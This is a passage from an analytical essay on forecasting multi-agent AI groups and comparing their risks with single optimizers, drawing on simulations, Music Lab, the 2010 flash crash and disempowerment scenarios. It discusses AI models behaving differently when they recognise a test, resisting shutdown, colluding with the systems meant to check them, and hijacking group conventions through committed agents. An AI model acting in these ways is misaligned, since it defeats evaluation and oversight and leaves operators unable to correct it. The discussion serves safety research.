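All these methods need a description of the agents that remains accurate when they interact. Measuring each agent alone may not provide one. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and passed messages from one to the other but not back. They sorted the output into three classes. One class made up about 4% of each copy's output when it ran alone, but about 25% of the receiver's output when it read the sender's messages.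 The sender's output stayed at about 4%, so the receiver wasn't just copying it.

A forecast based on studying each copy alone would have been wrong by a factor of six. But replacing the sender with a recording from a third copy produced almost the same effect. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the live pair well by measuring the receiver's response to recorded messages, much as Baumann and Starnini did with their agents. A simple model in which messages raise the chance of moving from one class to the next also accounts for the main effects.

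The order of messages mattered too. When the researchers sent the same five questions in reverse, the receiver answered most of them differently. A response function that only counts messages can't capture this effect, and measuring the response to every possible order soon becomes impractical. However, GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, and these were hardly normal conversations, since the sender failed to produce usable text in at least 60% of rounds at the lower of the two randomness settings.

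Agents that learn are difficult to forecast for a different reason: a response function measured last month may no longer describe them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. The systems learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their users a seat, the restaurants' systems overbook in response, and hundreds of people end up without dinner while tables stand empty. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively a system exploits a regularity in others' behaviour, the sooner the others adapt and the regularity disappears. The same would apply to a regularity a forecaster discovers, if anyone can profit from it.

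### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast may itself change the outcome. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that brings out supporters of the underdog. To see when an accurate public forecast is still possible, let $R(p)$ be the result that follows when the forecaster announces $p$. The forecast is right only if

$$p = R(p)$$

Suppose a forecaster announces the share of drivers who will take the first of two roads, and drivers avoid a road they expect to be crowded. Let $R(p)$ be the share who take the first road when the forecast is $p$. If $R(p) = 0.9 - 0.8p$, a forecast of 50% is correct. A forecaster who doesn't know this formula can approach 50% by announcing the previous day's result each day, because the error shrinks by a fifth each time. If drivers react more strongly, with $R(p) = 1.1 - 1.2p$, a forecast of 50% is still correct,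 but announcing the previous day's result makes the error grow by a fifth each day. If everyone takes the first road when the forecast is below 50% and the second road otherwise, no forecast can be correct.

When a group has several stable outcomes and no preference among them, a public forecast can also determine which one occurs, so more than one forecast may be accurate. If people in a corridor hear that everyone will keep left, they will keep left, but they would have kept right if they had heard that forecast instead. A passenger who predicts that the car will reach the airport doesn't affect where it goes, because the driver was already going there.

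## How well does simulation work as a forecast?

A forecaster who has no formula or simpler model that works for a group can still build a copy of the group and run it. According to step 4 of the argument, this is the only method that is always available. But the copy reproduces the group's exact trajectory only if it has the same agents, rules, environment and starting state. It also has to run faster than the original to predict an event before it happens.

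A cellular automaton easily meets these conditions because it consists only of a rule and a starting row. A group of AI agents trading on a real market is much harder to copy, because the forecaster also has to model the other traders, the news and the people who instruct the agents. The copy can get ahead of the real group by skipping the time the agents spend waiting for replies. But if they spend most of their time computing, the copy needs faster hardware or simpler agents.

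Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, simplified the agents in their simulation of where people in Chicago choose to live. They represented about 2.65 million residents with 19,235 agents, each standing for about 138 people, and let similar households in the same neighbourhood share one call to a language model. One run of 15 steps still took about 275,000 calls.

### Many runs instead of one

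A single run can be badly wrong because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Forecasters therefore use an *ensemble*, a set of runs from slightly different starting states that all fit the measurements. If it rains in Paris in 30 of 50 runs of a weather model, they can estimate the chance of rain at about 60%.

Suppose an ensemble of 1,000 runs of the logistic map at $r = 4$ starts from values spread evenly between 0.299999 and 0.300001. After 10 steps, the runs are still within about 0.002 of one another, so they give practically the same forecast. After 40 steps, they cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and about a fifth of them are below 0.1. The map's values also fall below 0.1 about a fifth of the time in the long run, so beyond the forecast horizon the ensemble adds nothing to what a forecaster would know without measuring the starting value.

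If a share $p$ of $n$ independent runs has a given outcome, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 7 percentage points for the rain in Paris. The formula only applies if the runs are independent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes 50 simulations of a market for AI models. One company, Orion Labs, ended with between 7% and 81% of the market and was the leader in 37 runs. But the 50 runs used only ten different histories of early incidents, each under five sets of conditions. If runs with the same incidents always ended with the same leader, the standard error of Orion's estimated 74% chance of leading would be 14 percentage points instead of 6.

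Treating each agent, rather than each run, as an observation is a similar mistake. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed more than those of copies given the same information without a discussion. The extra change was small, about 0.18 points per trait, and copies that wrote alone for as long showed about three quarters of it. But because the eight agents share a history, Zheng and colleagues count each discussion as one observation, and by that standard a single run with 300 agents is also one observation.

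### Music Lab: eight versions of the same history

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) suggest imagining that we could rewind the world to the day of its release and rerun history several times to find out whether its later success was luck.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. There were two experiments, each with about 7,000 participants. In each, the site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate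 worlds of about 700 people, who also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds:

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\left[\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{ij} - m_{ik}\right|\right]$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the share of song $i$ in world $j$, and 28 is the number of pairs among eight worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves. In both experiments, the eight worlds differed from one another more than the halves did.

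The first experiment showed the songs in random order. The second put the most downloaded songs at the top, which raised the chance that a visitor would listen to the song then in first place from about 20% to almost 50%. Salganik and Watts report that unpredictability rose by about half, but the increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Salganik and colleagues found that the songs most popular in the independent group never did very badly and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost anything else could happen. The Los Angeles Times (2006) gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. So a record company couldn't have predicted which song would win, even with a perfect copy of the website and its visitors. Eight worlds also give only very rough odds. If a song comes first in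 one of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning runs from 0.3% to 53%.

A copy can forecast the wrong winners if it contains the wrong people. In a third experiment, whose 2,930 participants were older and more international, success was about as unequal as in the second, but different songs succeeded. "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two. The songs' average ranks correlated at 0.93 between the first two experiments, which drew on similar people, but only 0.52 between the second and third.

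The starting state also mattered. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a later experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' popularity figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

### Why AI agents are easier to re-run

The first two Music Lab experiments took 152 days, and each person could take part only once, because someone who has heard the songs can't unhear them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, point out that researchers can copy, control and re-run a population of language-model agents. Researchers can reset the agents' memories, run many copies at once and change one detail at a time.

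Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. For each of 13 models, they created one independent world and 16 worlds with visible counts, and in eight of those 16 they sorted the songs by popularity. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

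When the agents couldn't see counts, results hardly varied. When they could, models not designed for step-by-step reasoning were on average more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people when the songs were sorted. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics.

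In the sorted worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent world did, for all 13 models. A forecaster who has seen the real group's first 30 choices should therefore start the simulation from those choices. According to *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), early mistakes matter because once a simulated agent makes a wrong choice, the others face situations that the real agents never will. Restarting the simulation from new observations removes the mistakes made so far.

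### What 300 clean runs can rule out

An ensemble is least informative about events that almost never happen, and these may be the ones people most want to rule out. Suppose a group completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ per run, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 0.01$ that is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A group that fails in one of every hundred runs, on average, still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Therefore, 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

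To find the limit for any number of runs, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, the answer is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run took as many calls as the Chicago simulation, the test would need more than 800 billion calls. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so the forecaster needs about 4.7 million runs. A one-in-a-million failure has only a 0.03% chance of appearing in 300 runs.

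A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a company that runs such a group a million times a day should expect about one failure a day.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a rare failure with fewer simulation runs if they know the stages that lead to it. Suppose a market crashes only if a large trader goes bankrupt, other traders then panic, and the panic then spreads, and each stage has a 1% chance once the one before has happened. About 10 of 1,000 runs reach the bankruptcy. The forecaster saves those states, starts 1,000 new runs from them, and repeats the process with the runs that reach the panic. This gives a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million event from about 3,000 runs. An optimizer's goal gives forecasters some idea of which stages to look for, such as situations in which people obstruct the optimizer. They have no such guide for a group without an objective,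 which may fail in a way that nobody thought of.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

The $3/n$ limit applies to the copy. The error in a forecast of the real group has two parts:

$$\hat p - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat p - p_{\text{copy}}) + (p_{\text{copy}} - p_{\text{real}})$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of failures in the runs. More runs shrink the first part but leave the second unchanged.

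When Ye and colleagues reworded the personality description of their GPT-5.2 agents, cooperation fell by an estimated 62 to 88 percentage points, based on 30 runs with each wording. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show which description is closer to the instructions real users write.

A simulation can also fail as a forecast even when it gets each agent's average behaviour right. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which two people succeed if their second choices match. Real and simulated people both choose each option half the time. When the second person can't see the first person's opening choice, real and simulated pairs both succeed half the time. When the second person can see it, real pairs always succeed and simulated pairs never do, so the simulation predicts that showing the choice hurts when it actually helps.

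A simulation may also leave out people whose decisions matter. Zhang and colleagues simulated seven rounds of drug purchasing in China, using reinforcement-learning agents instead of language models. In an earlier simulation, only the drug companies had learned. When the government and hospitals also learned, the match with the companies that had actually won rose by only 0.006, to 0.790 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the hospitals' typical benefit rose from 0.38 to 0.86, also out of 1. Leaving out the hospitals' decisions would therefore matter little for predicting the winners but a lot for predicting how well the hospitals would do.

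An accurate copy can go out of date if a provider changes the model. Wu and Xiao asked agents whether they would give part of their money to a partner they knew nothing about. Within days, the share who gave rose from about 60% to 93%, although the model's name hadn't changed. The direction of some effects was more stable. For example, agents still gave less to a partner with a bad reputation.

A small simulation can also miss what happens in a large group. Wu and Xiao simulated agents who each told four others when someone cheated them. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and agents almost stopped punishing cheats. In a version with language models, eight agents punished cheating ten times, while 64 agents never did so in 945 opportunities. A test on eight agents would have suggested that gossip gets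 cheats punished. But Wu and Xiao could predict where gossip would fail from how many agents each message reached and how long it lasted, so a forecaster can sometimes account for group size without simulating the full group.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose it does so in 90% of runs and never fails in those. Then 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10% in real use, because only about 30 of them tested its normal behaviour. If it recognises every test, the runs can't rule out any failure rate in real use. A model's beliefs about its situation can greatly affect its behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues found when they changed what a model believed about its grader.

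This last problem arises for single optimizers as much as for groups. But a simulated optimizer can work around some errors in the copy, such as a few missing roads on the way to the airport, while a similar error can change where a simulated flock ends up.

### A simulated city checked against the census

Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated Chicago with the 2010 census. To see whether the city would return to its real pattern of segregation, they started with the census map, moved 15% of households at random, and then let the agents choose where to live over 15 steps. One measure of segregation is the share of Black or white residents who would have to move for the two groups to be evenly mixed across the city. It was 0.835 in the census, 0.716 after the random moves and 0.782 at the end of the simulation, so the agents closed about half the gap. The simulated racial make-up of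 the city's 781 census tracts matched the real one with an $R^2$ of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This is a weaker test than a forecast of something unknown. Most households started where the census recorded them, so the map must have matched fairly well from the beginning. The researchers also limited how far the agents could sort themselves by race, and the language model may have learned about segregation in Chicago from its training data. A simple version without a language model, in which households moved to the tract that best suited their preference for neighbours of their own race, reached 0.788. But Zhang and colleagues found that only the language-model version came reasonably close for Black, Hispanic and Asian residents at once.

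The five runs gave similar results, with a 95% margin of error of 0.005 for the final figure of 0.782. That figure was 0.053 below the census value, about ten times the margin of error, so measuring the spread across runs can't replace comparing the simulation with the real system.

### When a simulation is a usable forecast

A simulation can be used to forecast a feature of a group's behavior if someone has checked it against the real group under similar conditions and it got that feature right. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) accepts that agreement between simulated and real groups may be informative for this limited purpose, even when the simulated individuals don't behave like real ones. Music Lab's first experiment would have passed this test for predicting the songs' average ranks in the second experiment, but not for predicting which song would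 win in any one world.

The forecast should also hold under changes that should not matter, such as rewording the agents' descriptions. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) call for modest checks if a simulation only suggests a hypothesis and the strictest checks if it will guide policy.

When nobody can make these comparisons, as with a new kind of group in unobserved conditions, an ensemble only lists possible outcomes. The list may be incomplete, and its frequencies aren't reliable odds, but it can include outcomes that people wouldn't expect from testing the agents separately. *ODD+LLM* (2026) describes 24 agents that earned points by choosing the same letter, M or Q. Tests of single agents favoured M, but the group settled on Q in about two thirds of runs. The exact share is uncertain because there were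 only 20 runs per version, but they show that the group can settle on either letter.

Developers can act on a list of simulated outcomes without knowing how likely each one is. If one run in 300 ends with the agents deleting one another's files, the developers can look for the cause and fix it. They can conclude only that an outcome is probably uncommon in the simulation if it never appears in the runs.

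## Are groups without an objective safer or more dangerous?

A group can be harder to predict than an optimizer without being more dangerous. This is a problem for the fifth step of the argument, which is that a group nobody can forecast is more dangerous than an optimizer with a known goal. For example, a thief who wants one particular painting is easier to predict than a toddler with a box of crayons, but the thief is a greater threat to a museum.

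A forecast makes people safer only if they can act on it. An amateur who plays Kasparov can be almost certain of losing and still can't avoid it. If a powerful system has a harmful goal, its ability to overcome most obstacles makes the harm both predictable and hard to prevent.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants AI to run its warehouses and can use either a single system with a goal or a group of agents without a shared one. Let $p$ be the chance of a serious failure in a given year, $L$ the loss if nobody intervenes, and $c$ the chance that someone intervenes in time to prevent the loss. The expected loss per year is

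$$p\,L\,(1-c)$$

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | Optimizer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1% × £1,000m × 0.8 = £8m | 20% × £100m × 0.2 = £4m |
| The group's failures spread faster | 1% × £1,000m × 0.8 = £8m | 20% × £100m × 0.8 = £16m |
| The optimizer also controls more | 1% × £5,000m × 0.8 = £40m | 20% × £100m × 0.8 = £16m |

In the first row, the group is safer because people stop 80% of its failures in time. If its failures spread so fast that people stop only 20% of them, the optimizer is safer. If the optimizer could also lose five times as much, the group is safer again. The group fails 20 times as often as the optimizer in every row, so how often each one fails doesn't determine which is safer.

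The formula counts ten losses of £100 million the same as one of £1,000 million. A company with reserves of £500 million could survive any one of the group's failures but not the optimizer's. This favours the group only if £100 million is the most it can lose in a single failure. That is probably the hardest number in the table to check, because a few hundred test runs are unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-million failure.

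### Why a group without a goal may be easier to correct

Under the instrumental convergence thesis, a capable AI system with a harmful goal might gather resources, resist being switched off and hide its actions. A group without an objective has no goal to protect in these ways. If a programmer changes one of the rules that Reynolds's boids follow, the flock flies differently, and no boid tries to restore the old rule.

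Such a group is also unlikely to cause harm that requires a long series of precise steps. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular choices, each between two options. Agents that choose at random make all 20 with probability $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million, whereas an optimizer aiming for the disaster makes them on purpose. But many disasters don't require precision. Aimless behaviour can wreck a machine, for example, because there are far more ways to wreck one than to build one.

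The members can still resist correction if they have goals of their own. Traders will fight a rule that costs them money.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that developers build many AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would have a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a chip or checking another service's work, and some would help develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, but no system would pursue a long-term goal across all the tasks. If the translation service worked badly, people could replace it and keep the rest. The service would have little reason to stop them, because its task ends once it has translated the document.

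In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) count Drexler's proposal among the plans for safer AI that implicitly rely on several systems. They also warn that AI systems might collude when a safety scheme depends on setting them against each other, so a service that checks another's work may not be independent. And people might connect the services into a general agent because giving one system a whole project is less work than coordinating 50.

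### Steering a system that nobody can forecast

People may be able to correct a chaotic group that resists little, even though the effects of a correction are hard to predict. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a chaotic system with small nudges. Such a system keeps passing close to states in which it would stay forever if it landed on them exactly. In their method, the controller waits until the system comes near one of these states and then nudges it the rest of the way.

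We can try this on the logistic map at $r = 4$. If $x$ is exactly 0.75, the next value is $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, so it stays there. But if $x$ is slightly off, the error doubles at every step and changes sign. Let $\delta$ be the distance from 0.75, and suppose the controller can change $r$ a little at each step. Then

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx -2\delta_t + 0.1875\,(r_t - 4)$$

The two terms cancel if the controller sets $r_t = 4 + 10.7\,\delta_t$. For example, if $x$ is 0.755, the controller raises $r$ to about 4.053, and the next value is 0.7498 instead of the 0.7399 it would have been with $r = 4$.

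If the controller never changes $r$ by more than 2.5%, it has to wait until $x$ comes within about 0.009 of the target, which takes around 70 steps on average. After that, much smaller nudges are enough. The controller never has to forecast more than one step ahead, but it has to keep making corrections, because an error of 0.0002 left alone grows past 0.1 in about nine steps.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people. One reader commented that good pinball players don't need to predict the ball's whole path, because they keep it in the part of the table where they can control it. Another replied that this only works with continual correction, and that someone who reacts faster can cancel the corrections.

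The logistic map is unusually easy to control because it has a single variable and a known rule. A group of language-model agents can drift apart in many directions at once, and a controller might have to measure and correct the drift in all of them. Designers may be able to make some groups steadier in advance, for instance by shortening the agents' memories, but that doesn't always work.

### Other people can steer the group too

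A group that doesn't resist its operators may not resist anyone else either. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested how many agents it takes to change a group's habits. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter, Q or M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few interactions and didn't know that they belonged to a group.

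The agents shared an interest in agreeing, but the rules gave them no reason to prefer either letter. Yet with all four models tested, groups settled on M more often than on Q. The researchers then started groups in complete agreement on one letter and had some agents always name the other, to find the smallest number of these committed agents that would make the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
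|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A single committed agent could convert 47 others in one case, but in another even half the group would not have been enough. Groups of Llama-3.1 agents that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group.

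*Indirect Tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this to sets of eight options, such as words for emotions, and used a mean-field model to calculate the thresholds for large groups. With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move a group from one particular word to another, but moving the group back took more than 63%. For some pairs of words, no number of committed agents was enough.

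A group that can resist a direct takeover can still be vulnerable to an indirect one. Suppose it takes 60% of the agents to move a group from A to B, but only 20% to move it from A to C and 15% from C to B. Committed agents making up 20% of the group can then move it to B by way of C. But fewer than 10% of the two-stage routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

In one case with a Qwen model, a committed group needed 17% of the agents to replace the original word by promoting its target directly. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third word and then switching to its target. If it switched too early, the original word survived, and if it switched too late, the other agents got stuck on the third word.

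An operator who tests only direct takeovers may therefore overestimate a group's security. Flint and colleagues point out that defenders could use the same routes to move a group away from a harmful convention. These experiments used small or older models and harmless labels with equal payoffs, so the percentages may be quite different when agents have reasons to prefer one option.

An attacker can also redirect an optimizer, for example by flipping the sign in the code of the robot from *The ground of optimization*. But that requires access to the code, whereas an attacker may only have to join an open group of agents to redirect it.

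### No goal to check and nobody to bargain with

If a system has a goal, people can at least try to identify it and compare it with what they wanted. A group may have no goal to check, and tests of its members can be misleading. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment, a Llama-3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from a coin toss. It chose M 48.7% of the time after one interaction and 56.3% after two. Testing the agent only before it had interacted with others would have shown no preference, yet groups of these agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

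People can't negotiate with a group that has no objective, such as a traffic jam, the way they can pay, threaten or persuade a single driver. It may also be unclear who should pay for the damage the group causes. Hammond and colleagues call for work on legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused.

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high. They also list seven factors that make these failures more likely, including private information, weak security and difficulty making credible commitments.

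Two of the seven factors directly concern groups without an objective. *Destabilising dynamics* are feedback loops, cycles and chaos among systems that adapt to one another. *Emergent agency* means that harmless systems can together have goals or abilities that none of them has alone. These worries are nearly opposite, because destabilising dynamics make a group harder to forecast, while a new goal would make it more like an optimizer.

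The taxonomy doesn't show that groups are more dangerous than single systems. Hammond and colleagues left out risks that a single system would pose in much the same way, and they say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many agents.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A stock market crash in 2010 shows how a group can do harm none of its members intended. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

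Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy E-Mini contracts had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its other investments. The program's selling rate was set to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

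High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly, probably bought the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Meanwhile they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, which raised the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster. If traders pass 100,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, such a program tries to sell 9,000 in the next, even if there are no new buyers.

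The price of the E-Mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%, and offers to buy fell to less than 1% of that morning's level.

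At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and began to recover when trading resumed, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

After the pause, a second crisis hit individual shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell had systems that automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. Without those firms, some orders were matched with token offers that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges and a regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

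In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as before, so their usual behaviour contributed to it. The short-term traders who stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of the 75,000 the fund was selling. Someone who knew this could have predicted that selling so many contracts quickly would be dangerous, though not the exact minute of the crash.

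In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". Five years later, US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel. Even so, his orders could have contributed only because of how everyone else's programs reacted to the market.

The crash also supports the case that groups without a goal are easier to stop. The five-second pause worked because the market had no goal to pursue by other means. But the safeguard had to be automatic and in place beforehand, since 15 seconds was too little time for people to meet and decide on a pause. It also mattered that the exchange stopped everyone at once, which gave buyers time to return. When firms paused separately, they left everyone else without buyers.

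### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Some processes may not stop so easily. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

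The friends share a goal, so they aren't a group without an objective. Critch's main example, the Production Web, is closer to one. In this story, companies start using AI to manage their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need human workers or customers. They sell people cheap goods for a long time, so it is hard to argue that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive.

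Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, companies automate management first, in another they automate engineering first, and in a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps favouring faster production. Critch therefore thinks that giving each AI system good preferences may not be enough, and that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure. He adds that some of these processes are beneficial.

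In a faster example, two countries each threaten to destroy the other if attacked, and a false alarm from one country's detection system starts a war. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if they believe the alarm and have orders to retaliate.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any sudden advance in AI or any hostile system. The economy, culture and government serve people partly because they depend on people. For example, a government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If AI does more of the work, that reason weakens, and people may lose influence over the government when they most need it.

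*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the change could begin with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams are more efficient than people working alone, they could win more of the work even if their output reflects human values less well.

These scenarios show only what might happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. That assumption may fail if the institutions that pay for AI research stop working properly. Gradual disempowerment may also not require a group. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI agent could rationally bring people to the same position without any competition, even if its goal includes their welfare.

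Using these scenarios to support the fifth step, from unpredictability to danger, raises another difficulty. A process that reaches the same end by different routes and recovers from disturbances is an optimizer under the definition used here. Critch prefers not to call such processes agents, but he thinks people can use them to predict certain features of the future without knowing the details. Predicting that the car will reach the airport is the same kind of forecast. If the Production Web is as hard to stop as Critch fears, its outcome is also predictable.

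A group can still be unpredictable in one respect and hard to correct in another. We might be sure that companies will keep automating but have no idea which will survive. A group can also be unpredictable at first and resist change later. People walking down a corridor could settle on either side, but once everyone keeps left, nobody wants to be the first to change. If a possible convention is harmful, people may not predict it and may then find it hard to reverse.

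### How selection can give a group a goal

The case for safety depends on a group without an objective staying that way. But if people copy some agents more than others, the group can develop a goal that nobody chose. Hammond and colleagues list such selection pressures among their seven risk factors.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and one of them has a fault that makes attempts to switch it off fail. Every month the company tries to switch off a random 10% of the agents, and replaces the ones that stop with copies of agents that are still running. The ratio of faulty to normal agents then grows by a factor of about $1/0.9$ per month. It starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 1 to 1 when

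$$\left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^t = 999$$

which gives $t \approx 66$. After about five and a half years, half the agents would be impossible to switch off, although none of them has a desire to keep running.

The same thing happens more generally. Let $x_i$ be the share of agents of type $i$, and let $f_i$ be the rate at which they multiply, counting both copies and removals. If these rates are fixed, the replicator equation gives $\dot{x}_i = x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, where $\bar f$ is the average rate. The average itself then changes at the rate

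$$\dot{\bar f} = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so $\bar f$ never falls and is a potential function. The group moves towards whatever gets agents copied and keeps them running, so it has an objective even if no agent has one. This also makes the group easier to forecast, because an observer who knows which agents people copy can predict which kinds will become common.

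This result depends on fixed rates. If an agent's success depends on which others are around, as in rock-paper-scissors, selection can cycle without raising the average. Selection can also favour safety if customers drop agents that cause accidents, because careful agents then spread.

The company could have avoided its problem by investigating failed shutdowns. It could also have made every replacement from a tested original instead of copying running agents, which would have kept the fault to one agent. So it is important to know where new agents come from as well as how the current ones behave.

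### What each side would need to show

People who think that groups without an objective are safer would need to show that someone can stop such a group in time. They could deliberately cause failures in a copy of a group and compare how fast the damage spreads with how fast people or automatic safeguards can stop it. They would also need to run groups through many rounds of copying and replacement to check whether the agents become harder to switch off. Finally, they would need evidence that operators can steer a group more easily than an attacker can. Flint and colleagues offer one way to measure this by calculating how many agents it takes to move a group in each direction.

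Showing that groups without an objective are more dangerous would require a fair comparison with a single optimizer. The flash crash shows that a group can do harm without anyone intending it, but not that one powerful trader with the same money would have done less. Researchers could give the same models the same tools and budget, with a shared goal in some runs and none in others, and compare the worst losses. They would have to try several goals, including harmful ones, because an optimizer may be as competent with a bad goal as with a good one.

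Both sides also make claims about how groups respond to correction. Researchers could test these claims by removing some members or changing some of the rules and watching whether the group returns to its previous course. If it keeps returning, that helps forecasters predict its course, but people will need more than a small push to change the outcome. If it goes somewhere else each time, it isn't resisting correction, but people would have to keep steering it.

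Gradual disempowerment needs different evidence, because it might take years and no single event would reveal it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research that Kulveit and colleagues consider most urgent. Researchers would have to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, find the thresholds beyond which people can't recover that influence, and measure which interventions work. The paper also says that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition. Without one, people might not agree on whether they had lost control until it was too late to regain it.
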